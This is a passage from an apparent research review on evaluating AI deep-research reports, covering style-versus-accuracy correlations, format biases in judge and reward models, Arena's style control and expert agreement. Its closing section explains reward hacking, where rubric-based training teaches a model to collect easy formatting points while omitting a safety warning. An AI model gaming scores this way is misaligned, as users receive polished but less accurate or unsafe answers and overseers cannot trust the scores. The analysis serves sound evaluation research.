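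The simplest explanation for the +0.90 correlation is general ability. A more capable model probably finds better sources, reasons better and writes clearer sentences, so all its scores go up. The nine systems in *CompareDR* seem to vary widely in ability, which would produce a strong correlation even if clear writing had no direct connection with good evidence. The correlation can still be useful for telling weak systems from strong ones.

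### From systems to single reports

A correlation between nine systems' average style and accuracy scores can't show whether a better-presented report is more likely to be right, which is what someone reading a single report needs to know. A system could average high on both even if its most polished reports were its least accurate.

*ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that investigates support tickets and writes reports on them. Across 987 individual cases, accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with completeness and 0.22 with clarity, so clarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the presentation scores were close to their maximum and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The overall score, which combined all the measures, stayed high even when accuracy was modest, because the presentation scores dominated it.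 Ticket reports are a narrower kind of text than deep research reports, so the exact figures may not carry over.

### Spelling, register and a lead of 18 points

The marks for each criterion can show how much of a lead comes from style and how much from content, which a total score cannot. In the Korean essay study by Park and Han, the model-written essays averaged 71.79 points out of 100 and the pupils' essays 53.44. Spelling and register, two of the 16 criteria, accounted for 8.19 points (44.7%) of the 18.35-point difference.

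The models always got full marks for spelling, and 70 of their 72 register marks were the maximum. The pupils averaged 5.28 out of 10 for spelling and 1.39 out of 5 for register. An essay gets full marks for spelling if errors affect fewer than 1% of its words, so a few misspellings may not lower its score.

The 44.7% can easily mislead because it is a share of the net difference. The models led on 12 criteria by a combined 23.39 points, and the pupils led on the other four by 5.04. Spelling and register account for 35% of those 23.39 points. Without these two criteria, the models would still be about ten points ahead out of a possible 85. They also scored higher on evidence, counterarguments and paragraph structure.

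The pupils did better on natural Korean phrasing, averaging 3.89 out of 5 against 2.71, and on creative content, averaging 4.44 out of 10 against 1.39. The three graders agreed little about either. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of their averaged marks was 0.23 for phrasing and 0.41 for creative content, compared with 0.82 for the total. One grader rated every model's phrasing above the pupils', while another rated every model's below. The clearest results therefore came from criteria where the models had almost no room to differ, and the pupils' advantages are much less certain.

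The small sample limits all these comparisons, and the four models, including GPT-4o, are now old. The graders already knew the sources of an earlier set of essays. They scored these 30 without seeing the sources, but they wrote down a guess for each one. A grader who suspected that a model had written an essay may therefore have given it a lower creativity score.

Real benchmark tables could break scores down by criterion in the same way. If one system beats another by five points overall, readers could then see whether the lead comes from better evidence or tidier headings.

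### Separating style from general quality

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among texts that are equal on a third measure. If r is an ordinary correlation, s is style, a is accuracy and g is general ability, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_sa − r_sg × r_ag) / √((1 − r_sg²) × (1 − r_ag²))

Suppose style and accuracy scores correlate at 0.60 across many reports, and each correlates at 0.75 with the general ability of the model that wrote the report. The partial correlation between style and accuracy, controlling for ability, is (0.60 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625), or about 0.09, so ability would explain almost all of the link between them. If the two correlations with ability were 0.65, the partial correlation would be about 0.31, so the result depends heavily on how well researchers measure ability.

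*CompareDR* has no separate measure of ability, but its other scores can serve as a rough substitute. Controlling for responsiveness lowers the rank correlation between readability and evidence from 0.90 to 0.71, and controlling for reasoning lowers it to 0.49. General ability seems to explain part of the link, but these figures cover only nine systems and are too imprecise to estimate how much.

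*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used 130 short speeches by learners of English, each rated by about 80 people. A program calculated a fluency score from pauses, speaking rate and similar features. This score correlated at 0.68 to 0.77 with the ratings on every criterion, including logic, as would be expected of a measure of general speaking ability. After Uehara controlled for the raters' overall score, the correlation was +0.44 for fluency but −0.17 for logic and −0.30 for sophistication.

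Controlling for the overall score makes those values more negative, so they don't show that fluent speakers are less logical. The overall score presumably reflects both fluency and content, so if two people have the same overall score and one is more fluent, the other has probably done better on something else. For research reports, a better control would be a measure from outside the reports, such as the model's results on unrelated reasoning tests.

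Researchers could also compare reports by the same system, which keeps the model constant. *CompareDR* has 40 reports from each of its nine systems. Researchers could subtract the system's average and the question's average from each report's scores, then check whether the more readable reports still have better evidence. Neither approach removes the halo effect. To rule that out, the people scoring accuracy would have to check the claims without seeing the report's layout.

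## Experiments that change the form or the content of a text

Researchers can investigate why style and content scores are correlated by changing one property of a text and holding the other fixed. Adding headings to a report without changing its claims should change the style score but not the accuracy score, and falsifying the claims without changing the headings should do the reverse. Both versions come from the same text, so differences in ability between systems can't explain the result.

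Changing only the form or only the content of a text is difficult. A program can delete every asterisk from a report without changing a word, but turning a paragraph into bullets usually also removes some connecting words, as in the list about the drought and the export ban. A language model that rewrites a whole report may change much more.

### Requests about format alone

Chen and colleagues tested how well agents revise their work, but their experiment also shows what a style score responds to. Five agents from 2025 wrote reports on 266 research questions. For each report, a language model playing the user drew three format requests at random from 21 samples, picked the most suitable one and reworded it to fit the draft. Its instructions ruled out requests that would require changing the content. One typical request was for a glossary to help beginners with terms such as "backpropagation".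 The agent then wrote a second version, and GPT-4.1-mini scored both.

The table shows the change in scores, in percentage points, averaged over the three question sets. The last column is the share of the first version's content points that the second version dropped or covered less fully.

| Agent | Requests followed | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Presentation | Points damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
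| OpenAI Deep Research | 98.5% | −3.2 | −14.4 | +0.5 | 14.8% |
| DR Tulu | 94.9% | −2.1 | −2.3 | −0.8 | 14.0% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 94.3% | −7.4 | – | −3.1 | 23.2% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 91.1% | −6.4 | −3.6 | −2.1 | 23.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 85.5% | −14.5 | −33.8 | −6.2 | 27.8% |

Coverage fell for every agent on every question set, by 1.0 to 16.2 points, and the drops are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 or less for each agent). Citation faithfulness fell in 11 of 12 cases. Presentation scores changed by less than three points in 11 of 15 cases and fell more often than they rose, although every request was about presentation. Most first drafts had little room to improve, and some requested changes, such as a glossary or a pull quote, earn no direct credit on the ten questions.

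Presentation scores barely reflected the lost content. LangChain's revised reports dropped or weakened nearly a quarter of the points they had previously covered, yet still averaged 97.6% for presentation. The agents that lost the most coverage also tended to have the largest drops in presentation score. A careless rewrite probably harms both. But anyone choosing between OpenAI's two drafts by presentation score would, on average, have picked the one with worse citations.

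The agents also lost content after other kinds of request, so these results don't show that headings or bullets push content out. When the simulated user pointed out one missing piece of content, the agents damaged 31% of the points they had already covered, compared with 21% after requests about format. Sonar's reports were most likely to have no citations when the prompt simply told it to reflect on the report and revise it (68%, compared with 21% after format requests). The agents may be rewriting the report from scratch when they should be editing it, though Chen and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand the causes.

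The published results also combine all the format requests, so readers can't compare the effects of asking for parallel headings and asking for varied sentence length. Some of the requests come close to asking for cuts. For example, one tells the agent to keep the core sections concise and move long explanations to an appendix.

More careful editing slightly reduced the loss of coverage. On a smaller set of 75 questions, OpenAI's agent lost 4.5 points of coverage after format requests. The loss shrank to 3.7 points when GPT-4.1 first turned the request into a precise editing plan, and to 3.1 when a separate model made the edits. But citation faithfulness fell by 31.7 points with the plan, compared with 19.9 without it. A larger OpenAI model, o3, showed the same pattern on ten questions. Its coverage fell by 2.4 points and its citation faithfulness by 14.3, while its presentation score rose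 by 1.1. Current agents may edit much better.

### Rewriting for readability

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FS-Researcher*, tried to raise their reports' readability score. In their system, one agent collects notes and another writes the report from them. On ten questions from DeepResearch Bench, increasing the rounds of research from five to ten raised the scores for comprehensiveness and insight, but readability fell from 51.93 to 51.66. The researchers attributed this to the denser, more technical style of the longer reports and added a rewriting pass. The instructions for this pass were to add context and examples, use less jargon, improve transitions and explicitly answer every part of the question, without changing the core ideas.

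After the rewrite, the readability score rose from 51.66 to 51.92, and none of the other three dimensions changed by more than 0.2. If the benchmark's reference report had scored 8 out of 10 for readability, the new report's score would have risen from about 8.55 to about 8.64.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewriting recovers readability without harming the content. That may be true, but a difference of a quarter of a point on ten questions, reported without a margin of error, is weak evidence. The drop that the rewrite was meant to repair was just as small. The instructions also asked for examples and complete answers, so the rewrite changed more than form. The researchers left the rewrite out of their standard system because they had based its instructions on observations specific to this benchmark.

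Scores changed much more when the agent wrote the whole report in one go instead of section by section. With the same notes, readability fell by 4.8 points, comprehensiveness by 4.9 and insight by 8.8. The scores don't show whether the agent left material out or the judge model gave less credit for the same material because the prose was worse.

### Outdated facts and faulty reasoning

In three tests, Ben Avraham and colleagues instead made the content worse to see whether the content scores from DeepResearch Bench and their own benchmark, *DREAM*, would fall.

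The first test used 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. An agent wrote three reports on each question. One drew on information up to December 2025, another used only search results from before January 2025, and the third used only those from before January 2024.

| Average score | Current | To January 2025 | To January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
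| DeepResearch Bench: comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| DeepResearch Bench: insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| *DREAM*: key information | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

DeepResearch Bench's scores hardly changed when the information in a report was nearly a year old. On a question about the current pope, its comprehensiveness score even rose from 48.29 to 55.75 as the information got older, while *DREAM*'s score fell from 64 to 0. DeepResearch Bench's criteria for the TikTok question include whether a report gives the deadline for selling the company, and an old report can meet them with an old deadline. *DREAM* gives its judge model a checklist that an agent has compiled from current web pages, so outdated reports were almost bound to fail. The test shows that a judge needs current information, but the comparison favored *DREAM*.

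For the second test, the researchers produced ten pairs of reports from the same source material. One report in each pair had sound reasoning, and the other had circular arguments, cherry-picked evidence or unsupported causal claims in equally fluent prose. The overall DeepResearch Bench score averaged about 9% lower for the flawed reports, and several of them scored higher than the sound report in their pair. *DREAM*'s reasoning score averaged about 40% lower for the flawed reports.

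For the third test, on citations, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a source that supported it. One true claim was that modern cars with synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between oil changes. Its false counterpart was that oil must be changed every 3,000 miles, and it cited a page that gave the same advice. As the researchers replaced true claims with false ones, DeepResearch Bench's citation score stayed near 100%, even when every claim was false. *DREAM*'s factuality score, which comes from an independent web search, fell almost in proportion to the increase in false claims. The citation score was working as designed, since it measures whether cited sources support the claims, and an inaccurate source can support a false claim.

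Ben Avraham and colleagues don't report style scores for any of these texts. A drop in their writing score for the flawed but fluent reports would have pointed to a halo effect, while no change would have supported the view that the score measures form alone. The tests still matter for the quality claim because the evidence for it is often a correlation between style and content scores, which is weak evidence if the content scores can't detect errors.

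### Flawed answers and early judge models

Research on short chatbot answers had raised this problem years earlier. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions and edited them by hand where necessary. The versions differed in factual errors, language errors and length. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared them in pairs, 5,280 comparisons in all, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200.

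The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every version started at 1,000, and a version with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. The answers in the table had about 100 words, or about 50 if marked as short.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
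| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors 90 points above correct answers in bad grammar, which implies that it would choose the false answer about 63% of the time. The experts' ratings imply a rate of about 22%. GPT-4 did detect false claims, since it rated correct answers in good grammar far above those with major errors, by a wider margin than the experts did. Its weakness was in weighing factual errors against bad grammar. The crowd workers barely distinguished between any of the long answers, so their votes would have been a poor standard for checking a judge model.

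The early judge models also reacted strongly to tone and length. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a small model's answers to 500 chatbot questions and had GPT-4o mini compare them with GPT-4's answers. For one alteration, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, a language model rewrote the answers after being told not to change the factual claims.

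| Alteration | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording without unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The title overstates these results. Repetitive wording, one of the three style changes, lowered the score less than the factual error did, which suggests that variety in the prose had little effect on the judge's scores. The changes also differed in size, because one wrong fact affects a sentence or two and a sarcastic tone affects the whole answer. A fairer test would have compared sarcasm with an answer that was wrong throughout.

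Feuer and colleagues also had four judge models score several criteria alongside their overall preference. Across the models being compared, style had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, correctness 0.88 and conciseness 0.11. The researchers think this shows that judges give style the most weight. But it could equally be a halo effect, in which the judges' overall preference influenced their style scores.

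### The same answer with and without bold type

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of format much more cleanly by taking chatbot answers that contained a feature such as bold type and removing only that feature. This gave them 200 pairs of answers per feature. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and six other models, mostly reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The table shows how often five of the seven chose the version with the feature, with ties counted as half. A model unaffected by format would score about 50%.

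| Model | Bold type | Lists | Links | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 55.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 28.0% |

Four of these models strongly preferred bold type, and OffsetBias did so less strongly, but the models disagreed about links and emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained to remove different biases. It had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists. Format bias therefore consists of several separate preferences, and removing one may leave the others in place or strengthen them.

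A judge that has to choose between two otherwise identical answers could reasonably pick the one with clearer formatting, since the reading experiments found that headings and bold type help people remember a text. This preference is a problem when it outweighs a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which bold type led GPT-4 to prefer the worse answer, but they don't say how common these were.

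A small amount of biased training data can also produce such preferences in a reward model. When Zhang and colleagues added examples favouring lists, equal to 0.7% of the model's original training data, its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

All these judge models are now obsolete, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models. The closest test of a recent judge is the revision experiment for *CompareDR*, in which DeepSeek-v4.1-flash usually detected deliberate changes to presentation. The experiment did not measure whether those changes affected the judge's scores for accuracy.

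### What it costs to correct the bias

As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues deleted every example that contained bold type or a list from a reward model's training data, which removed 57% of the data. They also trained a model with two outputs, one for quality and one for the amount of formatting, so that a developer could discard the second. Accuracy in the table is the unweighted average over four groups of test questions in which the model has to identify the better answer.

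| Method | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Deleted examples | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

Deleting the examples removed the bias but lowered accuracy by six points. The two-output model removed the bias without lowering overall accuracy, but only after an adjustment for the rarity of bold type. Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold type, so many batches of training data had none, which made the correction unstable. Without the adjustment, correcting for bold type alone lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points, depending on the group of questions.

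In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) correct a reward model without retraining it. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or overlap with the question. Whenever the model scores an answer, they replace the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with a fixed typical value. They compare this with two existing methods that adjust the score for length. The better answer has the richer style in the "easy" questions of their test and the plainer style in the "hard" ones.

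| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty for length | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Estimated effect of length removed | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neurons held fixed | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the usual trade-off, in which a model gets better at the hard questions and worse at the easy ones, but mostly because it changes so little. Accuracy on the hard questions rose by about two points for one model and fell by almost one for the other. Removing the estimated effect of length overcorrected FsfairX, which ended up much better at recognising good plain answers than good formatted ones. For that model, the simple penalty gave the best overall accuracy on this test, 73.0%, compared with 71.3% without correction.

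The neuron method did look better in a further test. Llama-3-8B won 50.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when trained on preferences from the GRM model corrected with this method, compared with 47.5% when the GRM model was uncorrected and 40.2% when it was corrected with the fixed length penalty. But the judge in these comparisons was itself a GPT-4 model, which may have had the same bias toward long, formatted answers.

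Most benchmarks for deep research reports use commercial judge models. Benchmark developers can't retrain these models or access their neurons, but they can change what the judge sees and what it scores. In the published version of *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that judge models assessed facts better when they scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, though this did not significantly help crowd workers. A developer could also strip the Markdown from a report before the judge scores its accuracy. That would hide the bold type and headings, but the judge would still see the report's length and how well its sentences read.

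## What readers and experts prefer

A judge model's preference for bold type would matter less if readers shared it. Most of the evidence about readers comes from public voting sites, where a user asks a question, sees two anonymous answers and picks one. A vote shows which answer the user preferred, but not whether that answer was accurate or useful to the user.

### Votes on length, headings, lists and bold type

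The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 within the research group LMSYS and is now a company called Arena. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

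P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. Logistic regression estimates all the strengths and weights together. In the version that LMSYS (2024) published, z is a normalised form of

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

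An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02 before normalisation, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The formula is less suitable for headings. Ten headings against none and one heading against none both give 1, so the result is weak evidence of how many headings voters want.

The weights below come from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025). The last column applies the formula to two equally strong models whose answers differ by one unit in a single feature. One unit is presumably one standard deviation, the usual choice for making features comparable.

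| Feature | Weight (γ) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold type | 0.0135 | 50.3% |

Length matters far more than headings, lists and bold type. An answer one unit ahead on all three together would win only about 51.6% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold type was far stronger, at 89.5%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the voters never saw two versions of the same answer. Longer answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate in the regression.

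The same analysis used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a figure that doesn't adjust for other differences between the answers. "Neutral" meant calm, factual and objective, which is how most people would want a research report to sound. Votes on chatbot answers may therefore be a poor guide to what people want from reports.

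Style predicts votes only moderately well. A blogger, ascl1u, used 11 simple measures of length, complexity and formatting to predict the winners of about 98,000 comparisons. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences in the models' general ability may explain some of this result.

### Whether style misleads voters

These weights are associations, because nobody assigned headings or length to the answers at random. The formula includes a separate strength for each model, so the weight for length in effect measures whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. That might happen because voters like long answers, or because there was more to say in answer to those questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both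 longer and better.

Votes on a second platform also need cautious interpretation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes shows users a rival answer and asks them to choose. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. They probably don't like waiting for its own sake. Scale AI suggests that users associate a wait with careful thought, but accepts that its regression may have missed a factor. A missing factor could also make headings look more popular than they are.

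If formatting does win votes, voters may be mistaking a tidy answer for a correct one, or they may want formatting for its own sake. Wu and Aji's results from crowd workers suggest that voters often miss factual errors, but the reading experiments showed that headings can help readers. The answers from OpenAI's o3 that Scale AI's users saw often lacked Markdown, and o3 rose from ninth place to fifth once the ranking allowed for this. A user who marked o3 down for an unbroken block of text wasn't necessarily mistaking tidiness for correctness.

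Which ranking a person should use depends on why style affects votes. If style misleads voters, the ranking that controls for it is the better guide to substance, but the ordinary ranking better predicts which model people would enjoy using if they want the style. Length may also partly reflect thoroughness, in which case controlling for it unfairly penalises thorough models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length, and the votes can't show whether it had been padding its answers or covering more of the question.

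Li and colleagues hoped to settle some of this with randomised trials. Showing voters the same answer with and without headings would test whether headings make them more likely to vote for it. To find out whether headings mislead people, researchers would also have to put errors in some of the answers and see whether headings make voters more likely to choose the answers with errors.

Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That version was among the models that dropped when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

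An overall ranking may also hide differences between voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times. A person's ranking had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall one using Elo ratings, but only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry. The researchers take the lower figure as evidence that people want very different things, but much of the variation between people could be noise. These users asked 59 different questions on average and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. The two standard methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests there were too few votes.

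### How Arena uses style control now

Arena still adds style features to its Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. It publishes rankings for text, images, documents and search both with and without style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style weights were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. The April values are probably a fair guide to 2025, but the models and the voters may have changed since.

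The search ranking is the closest of these to deep research reports because its answers draw on web sources. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied the difference. The changelog doesn't describe the difference, but its existence is a good reason not to apply the weights in the table above to reports, since those weights come from ordinary chat.

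Human voters, like judge models, can also favour an answer because of its position. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from new comparisons that appear in the middle of a conversation. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, as Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured whichever report came first. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases as it does for style, by adding a feature to the formula.

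Arena has started to measure what users of AI agents do as well as what they prefer. A ranking it launched in June 2026 uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or have to try again. A download is a better sign of usefulness than a vote, because the person presumably wants to use the file. But it doesn't show that a report is accurate, since people can download one without knowing that it contains false claims.

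### Five experts and six systems

Experts who read whole reports should be a better source than chatbot voters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026) tested how well expert preferences work as a check on a benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. In this benchmark, a judge model scores reports on computer science questions for coverage, relevance and two aspects of citation. It deliberately has no score for structure, clarity or formatting.

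The researchers hired five experts, four of them with doctorates. For each question, an expert read three reports by different systems and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each question took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 questions produced 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. If one expert gave each verdict (first report, second report or tie) about as often as the other did, they would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be at most about 0.33.

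Ties account for much of the disagreement. The paper says that agreement rises from 55% to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one expert called a tie. Half credit can't explain that rise, because it would add only 22.5 points even if it applied to all the remaining 45% of pairs. The figure makes sense if those pairs got full credit. One expert would then have seen a tie in about 28% of the pairs, and the two would have preferred opposite reports in only 17%.

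Agreement also depended heavily on which systems the researchers compared:

| Systems compared | Two experts agree | Benchmark agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two of clearly different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same benchmark and the same experts could therefore agree 45% or 84% of the time, depending on how much the texts differ. Reliability coefficients depend on this too, as does every agreement figure for style scores. The benchmark did worst on the closest comparisons, which are also where a buyer most needs help.

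### Preferences and ratings of one quality

Experts' overall preferences between reports were a poor check on any single score. In a second part of the study, four of the experts chose questions close to their own fields and rated each report's coverage, relevance and citations before ranking the reports overall. The judge model's coverage score matched the experts' own coverage ratings on 58.3% of pairs, but matched their overall preferences on only 25.0%.

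Style scores need the same kind of direct check. If experts prefer a report that a judge model scored lower for organisation, the score may be wrong, or the experts may have cared more about something else. Hwang and colleagues asked the experts to rate each report's organisation and flow from 1 to 5, along with its informativeness and background. But ScholarQA-CS2 has no style score to compare with these ratings.

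The ratings give some idea of why experts preferred certain reports. Ratings of organisation and flow matched some experts' rankings more closely than others', and so did ratings of content. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that experts have different ideas of a good report, so a single set of weights can't suit all of them.

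That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Each expert ranked reports on at most ten questions in this part of the study, and no two experts had the same questions, so apparent differences between experts could come from the questions they were given. Each expert also gave both the ratings and the ranking, so a halo effect could have linked them.

In the part of the study closest to professional use, the experts wrote questions about subjects they knew very well, ideally from their own research. The benchmark's overall score matched their preferences on 57.3% of 75 pairs, compared with 65.0% of 60 pairs when they had chosen questions from the existing set. Hwang and colleagues infer that judge models resemble general researchers more than specialists. With so few pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance, and one of the six systems differed between the two tests. The experts were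 also paid to rank the reports and didn't have to rely on them in their work, where an error might have mattered more to them than an awkward layout.

Experts can also change their verdicts after seeing a judge model's. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases in which they and the judge model had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, along with any reasons the model had given. The experts kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the model's verdict or called the matter subjective, though specialists were less likely to switch. These changes are a further reason to discount the 97.5% approval rate that Shi and colleagues got from people who had seen the judge model's reasons.

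### Elicit's reports in a common format

Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to one format so that the experts wouldn't favour a system for its layout. Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature, came second of six on the benchmark but fifth with the experts. The researchers suspect that the conversion partly caused the lower ranking, because it changed the intended formatting of Elicit's reports.

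If they are right, layout can affect an expert's opinion of a whole report, even when the instructions ask about overall quality. It would also mean that converting reports to a common format can favor some systems over others. A system that writes for a particular layout may leave out words that the layout makes unnecessary. For example, a cell in a table of studies can contain just "no effect" because the row and column headings identify the study and the outcome. The same words are hard to understand when moved into a paragraph. A report already written in ordinary paragraphs would lose almost nothing in the same conversion.

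The layout of the whole report can't have been the only problem with Elicit. Fifteen researchers later checked 80 individual claims, seeing each beside the cited excerpts rather than in the full report, and many found Elicit's claims confusing. With Elicit's claims excluded, their agreement with the judge model on whether a claim had full support rose from 69% to 75%. Elicit's sentences may have been unclear, or they may have depended on context that both tests removed. The experts may also have been right about Elicit, and the benchmark may have overrated it.

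Showing some experts the original reports and others the converted ones would separate these explanations. Hwang and colleagues didn't do this, so Elicit's case is only a reason to suspect that layout matters. It also suggests that benchmark developers who strip or standardise formatting to make comparisons fair should check that each report still makes sense afterwards.

### Fluent answers and the work of checking them

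People asked to rate accuracy separately from style don't always do so. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate anonymous answers from several language models in three rounds, with tasks from different disciplines. The evaluators often merged criteria that were meant to be separate, including correctness, relevance and consistency. Fluent sentences, an orderly structure and plausible-looking citations made errors harder for them to see, which looks like a halo effect.

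Checking claims was a constant burden, and the evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The same could happen with deep research reports, which are denser than most chatbot answers. However, the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, moving from detailed scales to checklists. The shift towards surface features could be due to harder tasks, different forms or fatigue.

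People do notice errors when their only task is to check for them. In the test of 80 claims, the researchers read the cited excerpts and decided whether they supported every part of each claim. When the researchers disagreed with the judge model, they were stricter 85% of the time. They were checking claims rather than choosing a favourite report, so a well-organised section could hardly influence them.

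Journalists who examined AI assistants' answers found a similar gap between writing and accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Fletcher and Verckist (2025) in which 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, often with the sources. The assistants' style had improved, but they still misquoted or invented sources and mixed facts with opinions. A reader who judged them by their prose would have missed these errors. Those assistants are now old, and current ones may do much better.

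## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

If a judge model gives too much credit for bullet points, some finished reports get the wrong score, but when the scores are used in training, the same error changes how the trained model writes. The model being trained typically writes several answers to a prompt, the judge model scores each one against a rubric, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After hundreds of updates, whatever raises the score most easily becomes a habit, even if it doesn't improve the answers, a problem known as reward hacking.

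Most of the experiments below trained small models to write fairly short answers about medicine and science, so they are only indirect evidence about deep research reports.

### How easy points replace hard ones

The usual reward is a weighted sum, as Shan and Shao (2026) describe in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. If the judge model gives criterion k a score s, and the criterion has a weight w, then

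reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The rubric gives a warning about the bleeding a weight of 4. It gives a weight of 1 to each of two minor content points and four style items: headings, a bulleted list, transitions and a closing summary. A plain answer with all the content and none of the style items scores 6/10, or 0.60. A formatted answer with everything except the warning also scores 0.60. If the rubric had a fifth style item and the formatted answer met it, that answer would score 0.64 and the plain one 0.55.

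Training makes this worse because some items are easier to learn than others. Suppose the model includes each of the four style items half the time and the warning 20% of the time. If a few updates make it include the style items every time, its average reward rises by 4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.20. If the same number of updates raises the chance of a warning to 30%, the reward rises by only 4 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.04. The model will therefore learn to include the style items well before it learns to include the warning.

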